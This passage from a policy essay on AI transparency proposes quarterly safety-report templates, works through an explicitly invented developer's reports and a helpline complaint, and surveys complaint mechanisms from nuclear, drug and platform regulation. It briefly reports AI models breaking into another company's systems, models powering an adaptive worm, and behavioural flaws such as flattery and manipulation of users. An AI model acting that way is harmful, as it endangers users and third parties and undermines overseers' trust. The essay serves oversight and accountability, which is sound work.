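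| Signatory | A named senior officer who confirms that the inventory is complete |

The report should have few fixed measures, because each one adds a chance of a false alarm. If that chance is 5% per measure each quarter, five independent measures will produce at least one false alarm in 23% of quarters, and 20 measures will in 64%. One reasonable set would be the success rate on difficult hacking tasks, the success rate of attacks on safeguards, the rate of bad responses to users in distress (Adler wanted regular figures on this subject), the share of training changes that a person reviews, and incidents per hour of agents' work. An outside body should define the measures, so that companies can't each choose the most flattering definition.

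Anthropic has proposed and published measures of how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The third is hard to use in public reports. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how companies could log every computing job and publish the share that goes to making models more capable. They consider the basic method too easy to cheat but argue that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to detect the fall from 66% to 20% in their illustration, but not necessarily a small cut. Publishing the share might also make rivals speed up, so Charnock and colleagues suggest releasing rounded summaries and giving sensitive figures to regulators in confidence.

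The incidents part should cover more than the law requires. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad duty in US law to tell the public about dangerous model behaviour. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) says that after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in the summer of 2026, developers found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. European rules have gaps too. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Institute for Law & AI) says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software repository, and suggests that this may be partly because the scope of the duty is unclear. The IAPS guide deliberately sets a low threshold for including misbehaviour, to reveal warning signs early. Each entry should give the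 dates of the incident and its discovery, because a long gap between them suggests weak monitoring.

Outside review is the hardest part to arrange. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. Under the August blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, government examiners would conduct the reviews until enough independent firms exist. Developers would then pay those firms through a fund run by the regulator, which would also cap how much of a firm's revenue could come from one developer. Because a full review every quarter would be expensive, a reviewer could check the inventory each quarter and examine everything once a year.

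Both the blueprint and Anthropic's transparency proposal call for a named officer to be responsible for a company's safety framework. The same officer could sign the report. Signing would give that officer a strong reason to ask whether a test is missing, although it wouldn't guarantee that the report is accurate.

### Two invented quarters

The developer and all the figures here are invented. At the start of 2027, the developer's public model is Model A. On 20 April it begins using a stronger model, Model B, for its own research, and on 10 June it releases Model B. Under the combined design, it publishes a short notice by 4 May and a system card on the day of release. Without the notice, the public would first learn about Model B 51 days after the developer started using it.

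The two quarterly reports contain these entries, with 95% margins of error:

| Part | First quarter, cut-off 31 March | Second quarter, cut-off 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Model A, public | Model A, public; Model B, internal from 20 April and public from 10 June |
| Inventory | 14 evaluations, 12 with published results | 17 evaluations, 14 with published results |
| Old hacking test, 200 tasks | Model A: 88% ± 4.5 | Model B: 97.5% ± 2.2 |
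| New hacking test, 200 tasks | Not in use | Model A: 22% ± 5.7; Model B: 41% ± 6.8 |
| Successful attacks on safeguards, 400 attempts | Model A: 3.0% ± 1.7 | Model B: 4.0% ± 1.9 |
| Bad responses to users in distress, 2,000 conversations | Model A: 2.0% ± 0.6 | Model B: 1.9% ± 0.6 |
| Training changes reviewed by a person | 70% of 1,000 | 55% of 2,000 |
| Incidents | 2 in 50,000 hours of agents' work | 3 in 150,000 hours |
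| Changes and corrections | None | New hacking test; first-quarter attack rate corrected to 6.5% ± 2.4; first-quarter incidents corrected to 3 |
| Decisions | Keep Model A on sale with its existing safeguards | Release Model B, with identity checks for customers who want its hacking features |
| Redactions | 2 results on biological weapons | The same 2 tests, and 1 result until the developer fixes a flaw, or until 1 October |
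| Outside review | Compared the inventory with computing logs | Same, and marked 60 of the first quarter's attack transcripts again |
| Signatory | Chief safety officer | Chief safety officer |

By the second quarter, the old hacking test is saturated, with Model B solving 195 of the 200 tasks. The developer switches to a harder test, on which Model B scores 41%. If each report gave only the current test's result, readers would see a fall from 88% to 41%.

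The developer prevents this by running both tests once on both models. Model A scores 22% on the new test, so the real rise is 19 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 28. From the third quarter, the developer can drop the old test and compare new models with these two results.

The report should not convert the old scores to the new scale. Model A scores 88% on the old test and 22% on the new one, a quarter as much. Applying that ratio to Model B's old score of 97.5% predicts a new score of 24%. Using odds seems just as reasonable. Model A's odds of solving a task fall from 88:12 to 22:78, a factor of 26. Dividing Model B's old odds of 39:1 by 26 gives 1.5:1, which predicts 60%. Model B's true score is 41%, far from both predictions. It is safest to print the two series side by side and mark where the new one replaces the old.

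When a developer replaces a test, it also has to reset any threshold based on the old one. The developer had promised stronger protections for any model that scored 90% on the old test. Model A scored just below 90%, with 90% inside its margin of error, and it scores 22% on the new test, so the new threshold should be close to 22%. If the developer set it at 50%, Model B would seem to be below the threshold even though it has crossed the equivalent of the old one.

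### Correcting an earlier figure

In the first quarter, the developer reported that 12 of 400 attacks on Model A's safeguards succeeded, or 3%. The outside reviewer regrades a random 60 of the 400 transcripts and finds two successful attacks that the developer's software had counted as refusals because the model answered in a language other than English. The developer then checks all 400 and finds 14 such mistakes in all. The corrected figure is 26 successes, or 6.5%.

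The second report should print the old figure, the corrected one and the reason for the correction. With the correction, the attack success rate seems to have fallen from 6.5% to 4%, rather than risen slightly from 3%. The fall is only about 1.6 standard errors, so the developer can't yet claim that its safeguards have improved.

It must also say whether the mistake affected a decision. If the developer's limit was 5%, Model A passed in the first quarter only because of the marking error, and readers should learn that its safeguards were below the company's standard for months. The old report should stay online with a dated note, because quietly replacing the number would hide this.

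Incident counts need corrections too, because companies discover some incidents late. In the example, the developer finds a third incident from the first quarter, which raises that quarter's rate from 4 to 6 per 100,000 hours. The rate for the second quarter is 2, but chance could explain the drop. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, at least three of the six incidents across both quarters would still fall in the first quarter about one time in six.

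The report should give totals as well as shares, because a share alone may understate a problem. In the review of training changes, the reviewed share falls by 15 points, while the number of unreviewed changes triples from 300 to 900.

Developers will look for mistakes more willingly if they don't expect to be punished for admitting them. The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation would protect companies that find and correct their own errors in good faith, while penalizing knowingly false statements. Over time, readers can track whether the corrected mistakes had made models look better or worse. If honest mistakes are equally likely to do either, the chance that eight independent ones all made a model look better is 1 in 256. Such a run wouldn't prove dishonesty, because staff may check bad results more carefully than good ones before publication, but that habit would also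 bias the reports.

### Cost and smaller developers

Charnock and colleagues did not calculate the cost of regular reports, but they expect most of it to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and set up a reporting process. Later reports should be cheaper, partly because large developers already have to prepare confidential summaries for California. But some tests will stay expensive, and long agent tasks are hard to run reliably. Delaney and colleagues would let developers cite a recent study that is still valid, and shorten the report when the risk hasn't changed. The inventory should then give the date of the original test, so that readers don't mistake an old result for a new one.

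A small company might struggle even with this. The August blueprint uses the same computing threshold as the state laws, but covers only developers that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A bill in the US House of Representatives would instead apply to models with more than 10 million monthly users, according to Legisletter's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026). The bill went to a committee in March 2026.

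These thresholds suit different risks. A company with few customers may still be training a very capable model, so it should report on dangerous abilities. A popular companion app may run on a modest model but affect millions of lonely people, so its developer should report on harm to users. A developer below both thresholds could publish a short annual report with an inventory and any incidents.

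Any size threshold will miss some dangers. Matias and Zhang describe University of Toronto research in which publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm that changed its strategy as it spread between devices. Quarterly reports from the largest companies would contain little information about such attacks. Matias and Zhang argue for independent incident reporting that extends beyond frontier models.

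### Boilerplate and training to the test

Regular reports tend to fill up with standard text. A company's lawyers approve a paragraph once, and it appears every quarter whether or not it is still informative. Allison-Hope and Wallace note that companies often describe their programmes and practices, when readers would learn more from the real risks and where they are concentrated. The template limits this by asking for numbers and named decisions. Developers could also put the changes first and let readers view every edit since the previous report. A part that has not changed needs only one sentence saying so.

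However, fixed measures let developers know what readers will look at, so a company could train its model on tasks that resemble the published ones, or improve its handling of the reported attacks while ignoring others. An outside reviewer can test for this with a second, private set of questions, written by the same people to the same standard. If a model's safety score rises from 80% to 95% on the usual questions but only to 83% on the private ones, most of the improvement probably doesn't extend beyond the test. The reviewer should replace the private questions after using them, since the developer may learn from them too.

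Public reporting may also lead companies to examine their own practices less closely to avoid disclosing what they find, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. Requiring a fixed set of measures reduces this temptation, because a company has to run those tests every quarter and a blank entry would be obvious. Fixed measures don't help with problems that nobody has yet thought to measure, which is another reason to leave exploratory tests out of the report unless their results affect a decision.

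## How can affected communities question the results and get an answer?

An AI model can affect people who have never used it. An employer may use one to rank job applicants, and a doctor may rely on one for advice about a patient. Parents may learn about their child's chatbot only after something has gone wrong. These applicants, patients and parents have no contract with the developer and can't take their business elsewhere, so pressure from customers does little to protect them.

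They might want to do four different things, which need different answers:

| What people do | Example | A useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Report a harm | Parents report that a chatbot told their son to stop taking his medication | Urgent help if anyone is in danger, then an account of what the developer will change |
| Dispute a result | A youth helpline doubts a published rate of bad responses | The evidence behind the figure, and a correction if it is wrong |
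| Propose a test | A patients' group asks for a test of advice about insulin doses | A decision to run the test or not, with reasons |
| Help decide what is measured | A trade union wants regular figures on bias in hiring | A say before the developer chooses its measures |

A single feedback form serves affected communities badly because people need different kinds of answers. Parents whose son is in danger can't wait for a quarterly report, and a helpline that disputes a figure needs to see the data.

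### The UN's criteria for handling complaints

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. They are not legally binding, but they include a practical standard for complaint procedures, which the UN calls grievance mechanisms. Under the principles, companies should set up or join one for anyone their business may harm. People can use it without first showing that the company has violated their human rights. A good procedure lets the company settle problems early and spot patterns across complaints. Shift's *Pillar 3* lists possible remedies, including apologies, compensation and guarantees that the harm won't happen again.

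AI developers have their most formal procedures for security researchers. In Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the company promises to evaluate reported vulnerabilities promptly. Thinking Machines' *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* offers a "safe harbour", which protects researchers who follow its rules. The UN's eight criteria show how far such procedures are from what an affected community needs:

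| Criterion | What it requires | Developers' security procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People trust the process, and neither side can interfere with it | The developer judges reports about its own product |
| Accessible | The people it is for know about it and can use it | They suit technical researchers, and Anthropic excludes residents of countries under US sanctions |
| Predictable | Clear steps, time frames and possible outcomes | Anthropic promises a prompt evaluation, which is less than a public answer |
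| Equitable | Complainants can get information and expert advice | Outsiders rarely see the developer's own test data |
| Transparent | Complainants hear about progress, and the public learns how well the process works | Thinking Machines wants findings kept confidential until both sides agree on disclosure |
| Compatible with rights | Remedies meet international human rights standards | The usual remedy is a technical fix |
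| A source of learning | The company studies patterns in complaints | A fix can protect everyone, but outsiders can't see the patterns |
| Based on dialogue | The company consults the people who will use the process | The dialogue is with researchers |

Security policies were not written to handle community complaints, but parents and patients have few other channels besides customer support and the buttons for rating a chatbot's response. Many of their complaints would fall outside a security policy's scope. *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2026) compares AI vendors' policies, including which vulnerabilities they rule ineligible. A company that regards a risk as inherent to a feature may not treat reports about it as vulnerability reports.

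Legitimacy is the hardest criterion for a developer to meet alone. The United Nations says that a company can't legitimately decide a complaint against it on its own. It should try to reach agreement through dialogue, and if a ruling is needed, an independent third party should make it.

### France's local information commissions

People who live near a French nuclear site have a standing local commission that can question its operator. A 2006 law gave these commissions, of which there are 35, legal status and powers, according to ASNR, HCTISN and ANCCLI (2026), which are France's nuclear regulator, its nuclear transparency committee and the federation of the commissions. Local elected officials hold at least 40% of the seats and environmental groups at least 10%. Trade unions and experts also have seats.

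The process runs roughly as follows:

1. The operator publishes an annual report covering safety, incidents and radioactive discharges, and sends it to the commission. Under a decree by the French government (2019), the regulator must also receive a copy within six months of the end of the year.
2. The commission questions the operator and the regulator. CLI Framatome Romans' *Assemblée plénière* (2026), the agenda for a meeting about a nuclear fuel factory, sets aside time for discussion after a presentation from each.
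3. If the answers don't satisfy the commission, it can commission its own expert study or take samples from the environment, as ANCCLI (2020) explains in a guide for new members.
4. The regulator consults the commission before it sets limits on the site's water use and discharges.
5. When the regulator consults the public on a new rule that affects the environment, it must publish its reasons for the final decision and explain how it took the comments into account.

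Outside expertise matters because a commission that relied on the operator's analysis could do little more than repeat it. In *L'information et l'association des publics*, an account of its work in 2024, the regulator ASN supports commissions' access to experts who work for neither the operator nor the regulator. Cordier, Cinieri and colleagues note in *Amendement n° CE182*, a proposal in the French parliament, that the commissions carry out counter-analyses and take part in inspections.

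The commissions' opinions don't bind the regulator, so officials can listen and then do what they had already planned. But in one recent case, outsiders changed what an evaluation covered. Before asking its technical experts to assess Cigéo, a planned underground store for radioactive waste, the regulator showed a draft of the request to about 20 organizations, including local commissions and environmental groups. According to ASN, it then revised the draft to cover climate change, among other things. The organizations had influence because the regulator consulted them before the assessment began. If an AI developer asks for comments only once a system card is finished, those comments can at best correct the next one.

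Inspectors often invite commission members to join an inspection, but the operator can refuse to let them in. The commissions are also short of money. *Financement des commissions locales d'informations*, a written question to the government from Laisney, a member of parliament, puts the total budget of the 35 commissions and their federation at €1.3 million a year. That is an average of about €36,000 each, enough for little more than one human baseline like the $24,000 example in the STREAM standard.

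The people who take part also do not represent everyone nearby. ASN reports that a consultation on the future of 20 reactors drew more than 300 online contributions, very few for a national question. In a separate survey, people living near nuclear plants felt poorly informed but showed little interest in learning more, partly because they found the subject too complicated. The CLI Framatome Romans commission held one public meeting in 2025, the legal minimum, and published one newsletter.

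Low turnout is a less serious problem for the commissions because they ask questions rather than count votes. One resident can correctly point out a missing measurement even if nobody else comes to the meeting.

### Reporting a drug's side effects

Anyone in the United States can report a suspected side effect to the FDA through its MedWatch programme. They describe the product and what happened, and don't have to prove that the drug was responsible. Patients can also tell the manufacturer, which must report serious and unexpected reactions to the FDA within 15 days. The reports go into a database that receives more than two million a year, mostly through manufacturers. FDA staff look for patterns, and every quarter the agency publishes a list of possible new risks it is examining. The agency may eventually require a new warning on the label or conclude that the drug didn't cause the reactions.

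These reports can't show how common a side effect is, because most patients and doctors never send one. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94% of adverse reactions went unreported. Analysts can still compare the drug with others in the database:

reporting ratio = share of this drug's reports that mention the reaction ÷ share of other drugs' reports that mention it

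Suppose 30 of 1,000 reports about one drug mention liver failure, compared with 3,000 of a million reports about other drugs. The first share is ten times as large (3% versus 0.3%), which would justify a closer look. An AI developer could use the same method to check whether complaints about one model mention self-harm unusually often, even if it didn't know how many harmful conversations went unreported.

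An organized campaign can easily distort the ratio. If a pressure group persuaded 300 more people to report liver failure, the ratio would jump from 10 to about 85 without the drug becoming any more dangerous. A rival company or a political group could flood an AI developer with complaints in the same way. The best defence is to use complaints to choose what to test, and controlled tests to measure the problem. Coordinated complaints can't change the result of a fair test, and if the test finds a real fault, it hardly matters that a campaign pointed it out.

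MedWatch works well for detecting patterns, but a patient who reports a reaction usually gets an acknowledgement and no ruling on whether the drug caused it.

### A right to reasons and an appeal

The EU's Digital Services Act requires an online platform that removes a post or suspends an account to tell the user why. The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform can't leave its decision on the complaint entirely to software, and it must give reasons. Someone who reported a post as illegal, including a person harmed by it, has the same right to complain if the platform leaves it up.

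A complainant who disagrees with the outcome can go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 for very complex cases. It charges the complainant little or nothing, and the platform pays the body's fees if the complainant wins. The platform must take part in good faith but doesn't have to accept the decision.

In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed, according to the European Commission. This suggests that outside review often makes a difference, but 52% isn't the platforms' overall error rate, because people mostly appeal when they think they have a good case. Platforms make millions of decisions and very few reach these bodies, so most people either don't know about them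 or don't think an appeal is worth the trouble.

To limit abuse of the process, the law also requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop handling complaints from people who frequently send obviously unfounded ones. This is much safer than letting a company ignore any complaint that arrives as part of a campaign.

AI developers could copy the deadlines, the reasons and the appeal. Appeals would be harder to decide, though, because an adjudicator can simply read a disputed post, while a disputed evaluation may rest on thousands of confidential transcripts. The adjudicator would need the kind of access METR has had at Anthropic.

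### Reporting flaws in AI models

Outsiders who find a fault in an AI model have had to either email the developer, perhaps never hearing back, or post about it on social media. Shayne Longpre, a researcher on *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), told Stanford's AI institute (HAI) that neither option reliably gets the fault fixed. HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) describes the three changes that Longpre and colleagues propose.

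Under one proposal, people who find a flaw in a model would file a standard report, so that developers can reproduce the problem and decide how urgent it is. Developers would promise not to sue or ban people who test models in good faith. A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass reports to every developer that might be affected and record what each one does about them. Sharing reports is useful because models trained on similar data often have the same flaws. A public record would also show which companies leave reports unanswered, which an evaluation inventory could not do.

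The proposal covers security holes and many other flaws, including false answers and racial bias in medical imaging. Its main weakness for affected communities is that a report is most useful when someone can reproduce the flaw. A researcher can run a prompt 100 times, but parents may have only a screenshot from their child's phone, and a rejected job applicant may never have seen the model. Someone at the centre would have to turn their accounts into testable claims.

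Outside evaluators have begun to write rules for disclosing their own findings. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* that Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, adopted in August 2026 separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. It defines a security vulnerability as a flaw that has a feasible technical fix and could soon help an attacker do harm. Transluce normally tells the developer about a vulnerability first and publishes it within 60 days, unless both agree to a longer delay and the developer is making a genuine effort to fix the problem.

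Behavioural flaws, such as flattery, manipulation, harm to users' mental health and sexual grooming of minors, are closer to what an affected community would complain about. For these flaws, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. Secrecy is less useful for them because there may be no quick fix, and publicity can steer people towards safer products without helping attackers much. Transluce may hold back some of its test prompts so it can later check whether the developer has fixed the whole problem or only the published examples. It may also skip the advance warning if a company has a record of retaliating against researchers.

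This is a sensible model for evaluators, but it has two gaps. Transluce allows exceptions where it has signed a confidentiality agreement, which it may have to do to get privileged access. The policy also covers only flaws that Transluce finds itself, so it sets out no process for investigating complaints from the public and doesn't require developers to answer them.

### California's public reporting channel

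Members of the public can already report critical AI safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), through a secure portal that SB 53 requires the office to run. Developers can use the same portal, which is linked from the Cal OES web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Under the law, each report is to include the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved a model in internal use.

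An ordinary person could rarely supply the second and fourth items. If parents reported that their son had taken a chatbot's bad medical advice, the incident would almost certainly fall outside the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, and few people outside a company know which models it uses internally. Researchers, contractors and security firms are probably best placed to use the channel.

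Those who do report have no right to an answer. The office "shall" review reports from developers but "may" review reports from the public, and the California Legislature did not require it to tell the sender what it decided. CalMatters (2025) notes that the public can't obtain the reports through records requests and that legislators may receive redacted versions. The office's annual summary will be anonymized, so a person may never find out whether the office took their report into account.

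The office could improve this without a new law. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that California still has to decide how to triage incident reports as it implements the law. The office could send each member of the public who files a report a receipt and a one-line outcome, such as "reviewed", "outside the definition" or "passed to another agency". It could also publish the number of reports with each outcome. If 95% fell outside the definition, legislators would have evidence that it was too narrow or that people had misunderstood it.

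### Do companies respond to outside findings?

Even professional evaluators rarely get a public answer. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, collected 1,120 findings about frontier models from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations. It classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard. Of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate public response. The paper looked for a model change, new safeguard or access restriction that the company had publicly linked to the finding.

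That leaves 25 findings, or about one in seven, with such a response. Companies must have fixed at least that share of the problems, and possibly a much larger one, because a developer may fix a flaw quietly or announce the fix without crediting the evaluator. The figure is therefore good evidence that outsiders usually can't tell whether companies ignore serious findings, but poor evidence that companies ignore 86% of them. The Belfer Center study found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had a documented influence on government policy, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

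Unless the developer has a duty to reply, a parent with a screenshot is unlikely to get a better response than evaluators, who have technical staff and a published report to cite. The researchers compared AI with sectors such as food, drugs and transport, and concluded that formal rules for response, repair and follow-up could make companies act more consistently.

### An invented complaint

This example continues the invented developer's quarterly reports for 2027. In the second-quarter report, the developer said its Model B gave bad responses to users in distress in 1.9% of 2,000 test conversations. On 9 August, a youth helpline in Lisbon complains that the figure doesn't match what its counsellors hear. Teenagers who write to Model B in Portuguese slang often get cheerful advice when they need help.

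The complaint concerns both a harm and a disputed result, so the developer handles the two separately. A member of its crisis team calls the helpline the same day to ask whether anyone is in danger. Within two days, the developer acknowledges the complaint and adds its date and subject to a public list of complaints, leaving out anything that could identify a teenager.

The helpline can't consent to sharing a real conversation on a teenager's behalf, so its counsellors describe the pattern to the developer and write invented examples. The developer doesn't search its records for the original conversations unless the people who had them agree.

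The developer has 14 days to decide whether to investigate. Its staff find that only 40 of the 2,000 test conversations were in Portuguese, and that Model B answered two of those badly. That is an error rate of 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6% to 17%, which is too wide to settle the dispute. Because Portuguese conversations were only 2% of the test, a rise in Model B's Portuguese error rate from 2% to 7% would raise the overall error rate by just 0.1 percentage points, so the published average could be accurate without showing the problem.

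On 23 August the developer accepts the complaint and publishes its reasons. If it had refused, it would have had to give a specific reason, such as having already run an adequate test, and the helpline could have appealed to the outside reviewer. A duty to give reasons makes a bad refusal visible and gives the reviewer something to examine, though it doesn't force the developer to agree.

The helpline's counsellors and the outside reviewer then write 400 new conversations in Portuguese, with matching versions in English. Before the test, the developer registers that it will treat a gap of more than 2 percentage points between the languages as a fault. The counsellors spend 200 hours writing the conversations, so at $60 an hour the developer owes the helpline $12,000. The reviewer passes on the money whatever the test shows. Without payment, a wealthy company would be getting skilled work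 from a charity, and only groups with time to spare could complain.

Model B responds badly in 28 of the Portuguese conversations (7% ± 2.5) and 8 of the English ones (2% ± 1.4). This 5-point gap is above the registered limit. Even without using the pairing, its 95% confidence interval is about 2.1 to 7.9 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

The developer answers in its third-quarter report on 30 October, 82 days after the complaint. Under changes and corrections, it publishes both results and adds a note to the old 1.9% figure explaining that it mostly reflects other languages. It also describes a temporary safeguard for Portuguese speakers and promises to test the permanent fix on new conversations by the next report. The helpline still thinks the definition of a bad response is too narrow, and the report quotes its objection.

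### Choosing what to measure

Affected communities can get a list of tests corrected by complaining, but someone else has usually chosen the tests. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. There were few outside evaluators, and developers funded some of them. Developers therefore have most of the influence over what readers learn, including which harms have figures published regularly.

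A standing panel could give affected communities a share of that influence. It might include helplines, patients' groups, teachers and trade unions, along with members of the public chosen by lot, since organizations that volunteer are likely to have stronger views than most people. Like the French commissions, it would receive each report and question the developer about it. It would need an independent expert and enough money to run a test, perhaps from a fund that all large developers pay into, so that no panel depended on the company it was questioning.

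The panel would need to make at least one decision itself to have real influence. It could choose one of the report's five or so fixed measures for two years at a time, long enough to show a trend. It could make proposals about everything else, and the developer would have to accept or refuse each one within a set time and publish its reasons.

The French approach would only partly work for AI. People near a nuclear site share a local government and a water supply, while a chatbot's users and the people around them may live in 100 countries and speak as many languages. No single panel could represent them all, so people without a seat on it would still need an open complaints process. Panel members also should not see the questions used in sensitive tests, such as those that check whether a model would help with biological weapons, but they could ask whether the developer had run such tests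 and how an outside reviewer had checked the results.
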